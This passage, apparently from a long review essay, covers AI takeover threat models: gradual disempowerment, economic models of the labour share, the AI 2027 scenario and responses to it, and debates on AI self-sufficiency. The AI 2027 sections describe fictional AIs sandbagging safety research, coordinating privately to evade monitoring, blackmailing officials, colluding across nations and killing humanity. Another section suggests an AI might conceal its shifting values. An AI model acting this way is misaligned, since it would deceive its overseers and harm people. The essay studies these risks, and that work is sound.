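In the estimates so far, AI systems eventually turn against people. The first part of Christiano's post also described human intentions counting for less without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops that idea in full, arguing that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if AI improves in small steps and no AI system plans a takeover. It uses "disempowered" to mean unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. At the extreme, people might be unable to get food, so the paper argues that disempowerment could end in human extinction.

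### Why economies, governments and cultures work for people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that large institutions give people roughly what they want, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on a less visible reason: these institutions can't run without human work and thought. It's easy to underrate how much this dependence protects people, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without them.

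"Gradual Disempowerment" uses a cup of coffee as its example for the economy. Farmers, transport workers and baristas supply it to earn money, and customers can pay for it because they earn money too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, is about 60%. If AI did most work more cheaply, most of that money would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to make what former workers want. No company would have to intend this. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide immediately.

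States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helps explain why governments built schools and extended political rights. It also restrains dictators, because their security forces can refuse orders. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed after troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. An automated force would have no soldiers who could refuse, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began.

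Ideas have also needed people to believe and spread them. A belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems write, choose and spread most of what circulates, a harmful idea could thrive without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced a moody, defensive persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models, some of which will now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

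### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that damage can spread through the same connections that might keep these systems in check, such as government regulation of markets and the influence of public opinion on governments. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their profits to sway both legislators and the public.

Attempts to help can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer need wages, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Their safety then rests entirely on the government continuing to care about them.

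Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable and perhaps richer than ever but have less and less control over what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but little influence over the states around them. Absolute disempowerment could happen if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, or if companies stopped maintaining supply chains that served only people.

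Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI systems to defect together, since every system could be doing what its owner asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. The number of copies matters much less than what they do. A country that ran 100 million copies to write advertisements would still need its people to govern it, but it might not if it ran one million copies to collect taxes, police the streets and judge court cases.

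### Scale without a number

Kulveit and colleagues don't name a level of AI use at which people lose their influence. They write that labour's share of income could gradually tend toward zero, that AI systems could make a growing proportion of economic decisions, and that almost all economic activity might end up serving AI operations. They claim that replacing people throughout society would probably be sufficient to disempower them, but not that it is necessary, because a sudden takeover would also disempower them.

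*Gradual Disempowerment* lists the tipping points in this process among its open research questions. To find them, it proposes tracking the labour share, AI's own share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend unsupervised, and how complex laws have become. It also quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction, most likely beginning in the 2030s. The only indication of scale in his account is a set of automated physical industries that together could sustain an economy without people.

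One reason for the missing number is that a gradual loss of influence has no obvious end point. A government would not stop listening to workers because their share of income fell from 40% to 39%, for example. A threshold would have to mark the point at which people could no longer regain their influence, which depends on what they could still do if they tried. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. It uses a scale from 0 to 1 for human agency, but only as shorthand, and acknowledges that deciding which kinds of influence matter is partly a moral judgement.

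*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", past which rebuilding human expertise would cost too much for any institution to find it worthwhile. The threshold has no fixed value because it depends on the speed of AI progress, how much institutions have delegated to AI, and how the loss of skill is spread among them.

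*The enrichment paradox* (2026) offers a reason a gradual decline might contain a threshold. In its mathematical model, people relearn a skill more slowly the less of it they have left, so a profession that has lost nearly all its skill hardly recovers. Human skill then drops suddenly once AI performance passes a critical level. The most reliable AI does the most damage to skill in the long run, because people never have to practise without it. But the evidence supports only the rates of skill loss. Nobody has yet tested the sudden drop, and the paper calls its critical level a hypothesis.

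### Governments that live on AI revenue

The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on one part of this argument. Oil-rich countries often neglect their citizens because the government's money comes from oil rather than from taxes on productive workers. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies everywhere the same incentive. In an earlier post with the same title, Drago argued that governments and companies would no longer earn a return on educating people for work. Drago and Laine predict that whoever holds power then might keep it permanently, and they recommend that developers build technologies that keep people economically relevant.

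Drago compares the result to states that rely "predominantly" on a natural resource. If that means more than half of revenue, the point at which a government would reach it can be estimated roughly from tax rates. Suppose the government takes 30% of income from work and 15% of income from capital (property, machines and companies). With a labour share of 60%, workers supply three quarters of its revenue. They still supply half when the labour share has fallen to a third. But if the government doubles the capital tax to support people who have lost their jobs, it becomes less dependent on the remaining workers, who then supply half its revenue at a labour share of 50%.

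This probably overstates the danger, because much income from capital has nothing to do with AI and the people who receive it can vote. A government funded by taxes on millions of small investors would still have reason to please them.

### The labour share as machines take over tasks

Economists have modelled the labour share in detail, but not the loss of influence. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks, ranked by how hard they are for machines. Capital, which here includes computers and robots, can do the tasks below a certain level of difficulty, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. As long as some tasks still need people and capital is plentiful, human work is scarce and well paid.

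Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. The number σ measures how easily more of one task can replace another, with low values meaning that it is hard. In their model,

income of workers / income of capital = (K / L)^((1 − σ) / σ) × ((1 − Φ) / Φ)^(1 / σ)

When σ is below 1, more capital raises workers' income relative to capital's, and automation lowers it. The formula holds until Φ reaches K / (K + L). Above that, so few tasks remain that only humans can do that people also have to compete with machines on the rest, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital.

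In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour and σ is 0.2, so the formula becomes 10,000 × ((1 − Φ) / Φ)^5. If machines can do 80% of tasks, workers earn 9.8 times as much as capital, a labour share of 91%. If machines can do 90%, workers earn only 0.17 times as much, a labour share of 14%. The last column of the table uses the starting values from their simulations, 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour and a σ of 0.5, which match an initial labour share of 66% with machines already doing 61% of tasks. Both cases hold the amount of capital fixed.

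| Share of tasks machines can do | Labour share, capital 10 and σ 0.2 | Wage in the same case, as a multiple of its final level | Labour share, capital 4.6 and σ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | almost 100% | 3.1 | 67% |
| 70% | 99% | 4.5 | 46% |
| 80% | 91% | 6.6 | 22% |
| 85% | 63% | 6.0 | 18% |
| 90% | 14% | 1.6 | 18% |
| 95% | 9% | 1.0 | 18% |

In the first case, the labour share starts to fall sharply just after machines can do 80% of tasks. Wages climb steadily until then and soon afterwards drop by about 85%, so someone judging AI's effects by pay would see no sign of trouble until shortly before the collapse. In the second case, the labour share declines from the start, without a sudden drop, and levels off at 18% when machines can do about 82% of tasks. The difference comes mostly from σ, which economists can't measure well for an economy that doesn't exist yet. The first case also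 begins with workers earning nearly all income, which isn't true of any modern economy.

The labour share levels off only because the table holds capital fixed. Once machines can do everything, the labour share equals L / (K + L), so 99 units of capital per unit of labour would leave workers with 1% of income.

Korinek and Suh let capital grow in their simulations, so wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. If machines take over every task within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete. If machines do so within five years, wages collapse after about three. In a third simulation, a burst of automation causes a collapse, but some tasks always remain for people and wages start growing again after about nine years. In a fourth, the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year without ever reaching zero, and wages rise indefinitely.

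Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* is based on the 20-year simulation. She notes that wages collapse there because the model limits how complex human tasks can be. If people can always move on to harder tasks, workers can keep their share of income. People could also reserve some jobs, such as priest or judge, for themselves, and Korinek and Suh find that enough of these jobs would keep wages growing.

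### When the labour share goes to zero

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, concentrates on the long run, though he also traces the transition. He supposes that AI can eventually do any work, given enough computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. Employers will then never pay a person more than it would cost to run an AI that does the same job, so the labour share can't exceed

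H / (Q + H)

where H is the computing needed to replicate everything people do and Q is all the computing that machines can do. As Q grows, the share goes to zero.

This relates the labour share to the number of AI workers. If the world's computers could do the work of 8 billion people, roughly the AI population Karnofsky thought would be a grave threat, the labour share could be at most half. With ten AI workers for each person, as in Christiano's 2021 example, it could be at most 9%.

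Restrepo's figures suggest that a low ceiling on the labour share is still a long way off. He puts the computing power of a brain at 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP per second and that of all computers at 10^21, citing an estimate for early 2023. On the lower brain figure, total computing power would have to grow about 8,000-fold, or 13 doublings, to bring the ceiling down to 50%. On the higher figure, it would take 23 doublings. If an AI could do a person's job with the 10^14 FLOP per second that Karnofsky assumed, it would take fewer than ten doublings. These calculations don't forecast the labour share before AI can do all work, when it could fall for other reasons.

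Restrepo is more optimistic about living standards. He argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before, because they could always set up a zone without AI and work there as they used to. Individual workers could still earn less, and the argument fails if people in the zone would have to bid against AI companies for land or energy. Korinek and Suh found that when a resource such as minerals is in fixed supply, people end up competing directly with machines, even if some tasks always remain for people.

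Restrepo also argues that if half of all people stopped working, the economy would collapse today but would hardly change in the world he describes.

### Scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate what would happen to the US economy by 2030 under three sets of assumptions. They don't assign probabilities to these sets.

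| Scenario for 2030 | Labour share | GDP compared with no AI | Total income from work compared with no AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 59.4% | 1.6% higher | 0.6% higher | 3.9% |
| Substantial | 56.1% | 8.3% higher | 1.4% higher | 4.6% |
| Extreme | 45.2% | 32.4% higher | 0.5% higher | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI affects 30% of the tasks in the economy and does 90% of that work without a person. The labour share of income falls by 15 percentage points. The average wage is 9.7% higher than it would be without AI, but higher unemployment cancels nearly all of the gain in total income from work. Office and professional workers earn 11.5% less than they would without AI, while others, such as electricians, earn about a third more.

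Even in the substantial scenario, the labour share would fall almost as much in four years as it did in the United States in the four decades after 1980. Few people would say that the earlier fall left Americans unable to influence their country, so small changes in the labour share are weak evidence of lost influence. Korinek and colleagues find that AI has so far had only muted effects on the overall labour market. They leave out robots, politics and catastrophic risks, the factors that would most affect whether people kept their influence.

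### Voters and owners

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people would still elect governments and own companies after AI took over most of the work, but doubt that this would be enough to preserve human influence. They cite the writer Beren Millidge, who pointed out that Britain's landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them what the law was and how to change it, much as the government in the AI 2027 scenario comes to rely on its AI advisers. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* adds that official ways to object to AI decisions could make things worse, because institutions would look accountable while delegating more to AI.

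However, there is decent evidence that political rights can last a long time after a state stops needing someone's labour. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy with generous public services, probably because its democracy was well established before it found the oil. Pensioners in rich countries mostly do no paid work, but governments spend heavily on them because they vote.

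But Norway still needs human police, soldiers and civil servants, and pensioners live among working people who expect to be pensioners one day. Neither case shows what would happen in a state that needed almost no one. If a government decided to cancel an election, the people who could stop it would be those it relied on to carry out the order. The share of police, military and administrative work that people do may therefore be a better warning sign than the labour share.

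### AI systems on the side of people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over society even if each AI system followed its instructions faithfully. Such systems could warn their users about the loss and help them resist it, but a company's AI would also lobby for the company, a government's AI would strengthen the government, and a worker's AI might correctly advise him to let it do his job before a colleague's AI did.

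Among other measures, "Gradual Disempowerment" proposes giving people AI delegates that can argue for their interests at the speed of the machines around them. These delegates would help most where people lose influence because the world has become too complicated to follow, and much less where people have lost their bargaining power, since even an excellent negotiator can do little for a client with nothing to offer. Good delegates would therefore have to be available while governments and companies still needed the people they represented.

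### Comfort without influence

A low labour share doesn't have to mean poverty. If it fell from 60% to 10% while the economy grew sixfold, total pay would stay the same, and people would also have income from investments or the state. Restrepo suggests treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might not be poor under relative disempowerment, but still consider it an enormous loss because humanity could no longer direct its resources toward its own ends.

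Whether that would be a catastrophe depends on how much one values control for its own sake and how long the comfort would last. People who live well but have no influence can't do much if their conditions worsen.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. That is a large assumption if the losses are painful enough to provoke a reaction. In the extreme scenario for 2030, almost 18% of people in office and professional jobs would be unemployed, but they would still have votes and a government that needed their taxes. A reaction is less likely in the first case of Korinek and Suh's model, where wages rise until machines can do about four fifths of all tasks. Workers would have little reason to object until they were about to lose most of their bargaining power.

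## AI 2027: dated numbers of copies and robots

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025, is a story in which people gradually lose their influence and then die in an attack. They grow rich while AI takes over their decisions, and most see no reason to object. The story puts dates on the steps and gives figures for how many AI copies are working, how fast they think and how many robots they build.

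Kokotajlo and his four co-authors wrote AI 2027 by starting in the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they started over many times. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. The scenario has two, which split in October 2027, when a committee has to decide whether the leading AI company should keep using a model that seems to be working against it. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using the model and humanity dies. In the "slowdown" ending, it shuts the model down. The figures describe a scale at which fictional AIs win, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't claim that it would be enough in reality or that a smaller one would fail.

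### Agent-3, Agent-4 and Agent-5

The leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, uses each model to help develop the next. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. It therefore takes four copies to match one of these coders. Multiplying copies by speed and quality, as in the earlier estimates, gives 200,000 × 30 × ¼, or 1.5 million human-equivalent workers.

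This conflicts with a footnote that puts roughly eight copies of Agent-3 behind each coder, so that 200,000 copies would make only 25,000 coders, or 750,000 human-equivalent workers. The footnote adds that the eight may be a collection of smaller or specialised models. If those need less computing than full copies, that might explain the factor-of-two difference, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't say so. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* doesn't resolve the difference, because it estimates copies and speeds but not the number of copies per coder.

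It makes little difference to the plot, because coding soon stops limiting OpenBrain's progress. Even with 50,000 superhuman coders, the company improves its algorithms only four times as fast as it would without AI, because experiments still take computing power and each extra coder helps less than the last.

In AI 2027, Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, which equals the thinking of 15 million people. That understates its power, since a single copy at human speed is already better at AI research than any person. The copies experience a year of subjective time every week, and algorithmic progress is about 50 times faster than normal. In the race ending, the speed later rises to 60 times human speed, which equals the thinking of 18 million people. The slowdown ending, which starts from the same moment, has half a million copies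 instead of 300,000.

In AI 2027, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share a memory bank and work almost as a single mind by November 2027. Officials who use it in December find that it works at 100 times human speed, which would make the copies equal to 40 million people before counting their greater ability. A footnote on 2028 assumes an average of 200 times human speed, which would make them equal to 80 million people if the number of copies hadn't changed.

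These figures roughly agree with the *Compute Forecast*, which treats 500 words a second as 50 times human speed, implying that a person thinks at ten words a second. The table counts a token as a word and does not adjust for differences in ability.

| Time in 2027 | Copies and speed in the story | Equivalent people | Copies and speed in the *Compute Forecast* | Equivalent people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
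| First quarter | 200,000 at 30 times | 6 million | 300,000 at 23 times | 7 million |
| Third quarter | 300,000 at 50 times | 15 million | 500,000 at 36 times | 18 million |
| Fourth quarter | 400,000 at 100 times | 40 million | 600,000 at 43 times | 26 million |

The forecast's summary gives a million copies running at 50 times human speed at the end of the year, which is nearly twice as much total thinking as its detailed figures imply.

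### Choosing between more copies and faster ones

In the *Compute Forecast*, Dean expects the leading company to have 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027 and to use 6% of that to run AI researchers. Using much more would leave the researchers without enough computing power for their experiments.

The company can use those chips to run many slow copies or a few fast ones. In Dean's example, a thousand of the specialised chips he expects in 2027 could run either 440,000 copies that each produce 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies that each produce 1,350. The second option makes each copy 30 times faster but cuts total output by 93%. To reach the higher speed, the company must spread the model over more chips and serve fewer copies on each, which wastes much of the chips' capacity.

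Dean "naively" assumes that the company would value speed and number of copies about equally. The same hardware could run a few thousand copies if the company cared only about speed, or millions if it cared only about quantity. The figure of 300,000 copies therefore depends as much on a guess about the company's priorities as on a forecast of its chips.

Dean describes his estimates of world chip production as fairly independent of the story, but his figures for running AI researchers depend far more on the story's rapid progress. Between the first and last quarters of 2027, the model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion, yet improves from about the level of a median researcher to far beyond any human. Without that progress, the company would run fewer and much weaker copies.

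### December 2027, 2029 and mid-2030

In the race ending, humans lose control more than two years before the attack. The narrator says December 2027 was "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. By then, members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders talk to Agent-5 for hours a day, and losing it would feel to them like losing their laptop and their best friend at once.

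Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but it still couldn't do so safely, because people could probably shut it down, and they have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical power. It also has little reason to hurry. It wants to spread through space, and a delay of a few years matters very little on that scale, whereas a failed coup could end its chances. So it gives good advice, trades favours and occasionally blackmails an official when it is sure nobody will find out.

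In AI 2027, everybody knows by 2029 that the AIs would win if they turned on people. China and the United States have built up automated arsenals, and an AI called Consensus-1 has replaced the leading models of both. Most people wouldn't resist, because Consensus-1 has captured their political institutions. By then AI can overpower humanity in Karnofsky's sense, up to two years after people lost control. Christiano had guessed a gap of about one year.

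Consensus-1 attacks in mid-2030, after running out of room for factories. It releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors. In the story, it waits unusually long to be surer of winning, so the date reflects its caution more than its strength.

In the slowdown ending, half a million copies of Agent-4 fail to win because they lose their private way to coordinate. OpenBrain cuts them off from their shared memory, so they have to send one another messages in English that weaker models can read. Researchers then question older, isolated versions of Agent-4 about its work. The versions contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts the model down. In the other ending, only 400,000 copies of Agent-5 win, although Agent-5 is a stronger model.

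### Thirty-two million robots

In 2028 both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and people follow its instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year if they were self-sufficient, and it grows faster because they buy goods from the rest of the world.

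The story never gives the total number of robots at the time of the attack, but it can be estimated. If output starts at 12 million a year and doubles every D years, the number built over the next 18 months is

12 million × D × (2^(1.5 / D) − 1) / ln 2

With D equal to one year, that is about 32 million. The few million built during 2028 hardly change the result. The table also includes faster doubling, for a world of 8.5 billion people.

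| Time for output to double | Robots built by mid-2030 | People for each robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 million | 270 |
| 6 months | 61 million | 140 |
| 4 months | 125 million | 70 |
| 3 months | 270 million | 30 |

If output doubles every year, robots amount to about 0.4% of the human population. To pass 1%, output would have to double roughly every five months. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect trade to boost growth most early on and less as the robot economy outgrows what people can sell it, so the fastest growth rates would be hard to sustain without better technology.

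Thirty-two million robots also seem too few for the story, in which factories fill the zones and large parts of the ocean, then spread over prairies and icecaps. Either growth is much faster than a doubling a year, or most of the machinery isn't robots. Solar farms and automatic factories add physical capacity without adding to the robot count.

In AI 2027, the robots don't have to beat people one on one, because the weapons spread by themselves, governments have stopped resisting, and an army under AI command won't defend anyone. The scenario's list of weapons that Agent-5 might offer the US military includes undersea drones that would follow enemy nuclear submarines and attack them together. It suggests that perhaps a few thousand would be needed, far fewer than the million robots a month that the factories can make.

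In this scenario, the AI's power therefore comes mostly from its abilities and access. Robots matter more afterwards, because an AI that kills everyone needs machines to keep its chips and power stations working.

### The assumptions behind the race ending

The timetable depends on AI going from automating coding in March 2027 to superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call this pace roughly their median guess, and think progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. They are more confident in their forecasts through the end of 2026, which mostly extend existing trends, than in the later ones, which depend on how much AI speeds up AI research.

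The takeover also depends on Agent-4's developers continuing to use it after they become suspicious. They notice that adding random noise to its copies improves their results on some safety research, which suggests that the model may have been deliberately doing the work badly. But the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, so the committee votes 6–4 to continue. In the slowdown ending it votes 6–4 against continuing, so two changed votes would be enough to prevent the takeover, at least for a time.

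Agent-5 then gains access to officials and the armed forces. It persuades the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about the United States. Military leaders on both sides put aside their discomfort and take humans out of the loop. The loss of human control seems the most important assumption for the later stages, because armed forces under human command could still attack data centres in 2028.

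Finally, the scenario depends on the rival AIs siding with each other against humans. The Chinese model recognizes what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same in its place. Their aims differ, but they agree to support each other, and in 2029 they arrange a peace treaty under which both countries install Consensus-1. Officials believe it will serve both nations, but the two AIs have designed it to serve themselves. If the Chinese AI had exposed Agent-5 instead, both governments would have had a reason to stop while they still controlled some of their own weapons.

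Each of these assumptions is plausible, but it is less likely that all of them hold than that any single one does. That counts against the exact sequence more than against takeover in general, which could happen through other steps. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think it plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4.

### Defenders with AI of their own

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepted the story's technology for the sake of argument but disputed its ending. He objected that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. Yet the story also has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he thinks a world with such medicine would have much better protection against disease too.

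Buterin starts with the biological attack. Cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, quick warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Someone with measles infects perhaps 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so these measures would stop it from spreading. Continuous genetic sequencing of viruses in the environment could also detect a weapon that spreads without symptoms. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings.

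He expects such an attack to harm people, but an AI that already has a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail. This fits Consensus-1, which waits unusually long before striking because it cares so much about reliability. However, its patience also weakens the argument, because an AI that puts off its attack in 2030 can spend the next decade getting stronger.

Buterin argues that cyberattackers benefit only while they alone have excellent tools for finding software flaws, because programmers with the same tools can find the flaws before they release the code. He quotes AI 2027's figure of 100 million "wildly superintelligent" copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed, which would match 240 billion people. If so many minds couldn't write secure software for critical systems, he says, we should doubt that superintelligence would be as powerful as it is in the story.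 He wants people to have AI analysts loyal to them as a defense against persuasion, starting with politicians, civil servants and programmers, because their decisions matter most.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in the race ending nobody ever learns to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the second-strongest AI, which is supposed to install the air filters, would also oppose humans. He said a small company might work out how to build a trustworthy AI in 2028, but by then OpenBrain and its AI could use regulation and distractions to stop it. He also expected the leading companies to have merged or driven out their rivals.

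Kokotajlo feared that a trustworthy rival, even if one existed, could not overcome a six-month lead. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of one another, but he expected a company to lose more than three months by making its AI safe. The researcher Tom Davidson disagreed in the comments, arguing that six months seemed short compared with the years it takes to build new infrastructure all over the world. The story's dates give him some support, since Agent-5 exists in November 2027, more than two and a half years before the attack.

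They also disagreed about whether an AI could quietly neglect the research that would protect people. Davidson suggested asking it for the 50 best defensive projects and comparing its list with one from human experts. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo answered that companies leave useful things undone all the time and nobody can prove they mean harm. The researcher Lukas Finnveden thought staff who all wanted these defences would have much more influence over their AI than a few campaigners have over a company. Kokotajlo accepted that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted Agent-5, but he had imagined its leaders trusting the model and worrying about China.

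AI 2027 and Buterin disagree mostly about when the defences get built. If people have them before untrustworthy AI takes over the research, they would be much harder to kill, and the AI would need more robots to do it. After that point, people would have to rely on the attacker to build their defences. Buterin calls the leading AI's power to eliminate everyone else a "knob" that people can turn, and in his view no fixed number of copies is enough to overpower humanity.

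Kokotajlo also conceded that the ending was probably too tidy, because he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep the story short. He could imagine something closer to a messy war than one decisive biological attack, though he still thought the AIs would have both greater skill and the stronger position. The number of robots would matter more in a long war, since one robot for every 270 people gives the machines only a small advantage if most of those people are alive and fighting.

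### Doubts about the speed

A long-running objection to the timetable is that faster thinking can't replace computing power. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander answers that better algorithms get more out of the same chips and account for about half of AI progress since 2020. So if algorithmic progress became ten times faster while computing power stayed the same, overall progress would be about five times faster.

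Sceptics reply that researchers need computing power to find out which algorithms work. Cleverer researchers might need fewer experiments, but then the rapid acceleration couldn't begin until AIs were already better than human researchers. AI 2027 partly allows for this by having Agent-3 speed up research only fourfold. It depends much more on Agent-4, whose 50-fold speedup assumes that superhuman researchers can learn far more from each experiment.

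METR (2025) asked experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, about a milder version of this acceleration, in the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. The median expert gave a 20.5% chance, and the median superforecaster 18%, that this growth would become three times as fast if AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. Both groups thought a significant speedup in building physical computing power unlikely, and expected the fastest gains in improvements made to models after their main training. By comparison, Alexander's method of averaging the two halves implies that Agent-4 would speed up AI progress about 25 times.

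These are forecasters' opinions from 2025 about something that has never happened. They are evidence that the story's pace is far from the consensus, but weak evidence that it is wrong. As of October 2026, the dates for Agent-3, Agent-4 and Agent-5 are still in the future.

### Dean's slower story

Seven months after *AI 2027*, its co-author Romeo Dean (2025) published *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a slower scenario in which AI fully automates coding in January 2033, almost six years after Agent-3 does in *AI 2027*. He wrote it on three Sundays and considers it a very central story of how he expects AI to develop, so at least one of the five co-authors came to favour much later dates.

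In Dean's scenario, AI spreads through the economy before it becomes superhuman. By late 2028 four companies earn a trillion dollars a year from AI, about 1% of world output, and AI does more than 10% of the work that people did in 2024. By late 2032 revenue passes $10 trillion and AI does about half of that work. Dean calls this the "10% AI economy", although $10 trillion is only about 6% of the larger world economy he expects by then. AI's share of the work is much larger than its share of income because it is cheap. In 2028 a business subscription costs about $1.50 per working hour, and the AI does tasks that used to cost between $15 and $150.

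In early 2032 China has 200 million robots and the United States has 40 million. The total is more than seven times the 32 million estimated for the attack in *AI 2027*, but people are still in control. Most of the robots can do only low-skill manual work, and no AI yet plans the work of all of them. US unemployment reaches 10%, AI is the main issue in the presidential election, and the government passes laws that make it harder to replace workers.

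Dean gives two versions of what happens next. In the fast one, an American company discovers methods that learn from about a thousand times less data. It spends the early summer of 2033 working out how to make the new AI love humans, and by the end of the summer the AI is far more capable than any person. The training only partly works. The AI is fond of people the way a child is fond of toys, and it loses interest and eventually destroys them along with the rest of the solar system.

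In the slow version, AI has to learn on the job and doesn't become superintelligent until June 2035. China reaches superintelligence first because it has more robots and researchers and cheaper chips. By then people have studied the same kind of model for about a decade and can detect plotting during training. China's AI commands nearly a billion robots, and China's economy doubles every month. China builds a defence against nuclear missiles, the United States surrenders, and the AI continues to serve China's leaders.

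The larger robot army, with about 30 times as many machines as the one in *AI 2027*, overpowers a rival country without turning on its owners. Dean doesn't think China is more likely than the United States to keep control of AI. He expects slow AI progress to favour China and also to give developers more time to make AI safe, so in his story China both prevails and keeps control of its AI.

He calls the endings the weakest part, and he now expects China to take longer to make advanced chips. Kokotajlo, whose comments Dean printed with the story, doubted that an AI would simply get bored with people. He suggested that an AI that learned as quickly as a person might also change its values as easily. After a century's worth of its own history in less than a year, it could care about quite different things. It might foresee this partway through and decide not to tell anyone.

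## How many robots or human hands AIs would need to do without humanity

In AI 2027, the AIs have roughly 32 million robots when they kill everyone, and machines then keep the chips and power stations running. Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated what AIs would really need to do without people in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. They differed by a factor of thousands on how many people an advanced AI civilisation would still need, and by about 40 years on when it might need none.

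### What counts as self-sufficient

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep growing even if every human suddenly died. She counts the chips, factories, power plants and robots that the AIs rely on as part of that population. The AIs would have to repair the buildings and power lines that keep their chips running. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations.

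The definition requires deployment as well as ability. An AI that could run the power grid doesn't count if people still do the work, because it might not be able to build and place enough robots after they died. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary skills.

Cotra treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for human extinction because AIs that killed everyone without it would destroy themselves too. This assumes that the AIs want to survive and judge their own abilities correctly. An AI that didn't care about its future, or wrongly thought its robots could manage without people, might try before it was self-sufficient.

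Cotra also calls it a pretty late milestone. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that AIs could plausibly control the world while they still depended on people for key physical tasks. Carl Shulman made a similar point in an interview, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He said people could physically destroy the AIs' servers until the AIs either had something that worked without humans or controlled human society. AIs that controlled governments might therefore need hardly any robots, since human soldiers would guard the servers and electricians would repair them. Shulman added that people who didn't know the AIs had turned against them might keep building the robots.

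Cotra thinks weaker milestones may be more useful to policymakers. One is how many people an AI population still needs, and another is whether those people need expertise or could follow an AI's instructions. AIs that needed a million people would have to control something like a country, while a few thousand could be a group of willing helpers or captives. She guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees.

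### Thousands of people or tens of millions

Cotra thinks a reasonably sized AI civilisation would need millions of bodies for physical work, but that nearly all of them could be robots. People would do the remaining work, like the workers who pick things up and put them down in highly automated factories. She asked Lee whether only thousands of the bodies might be human.

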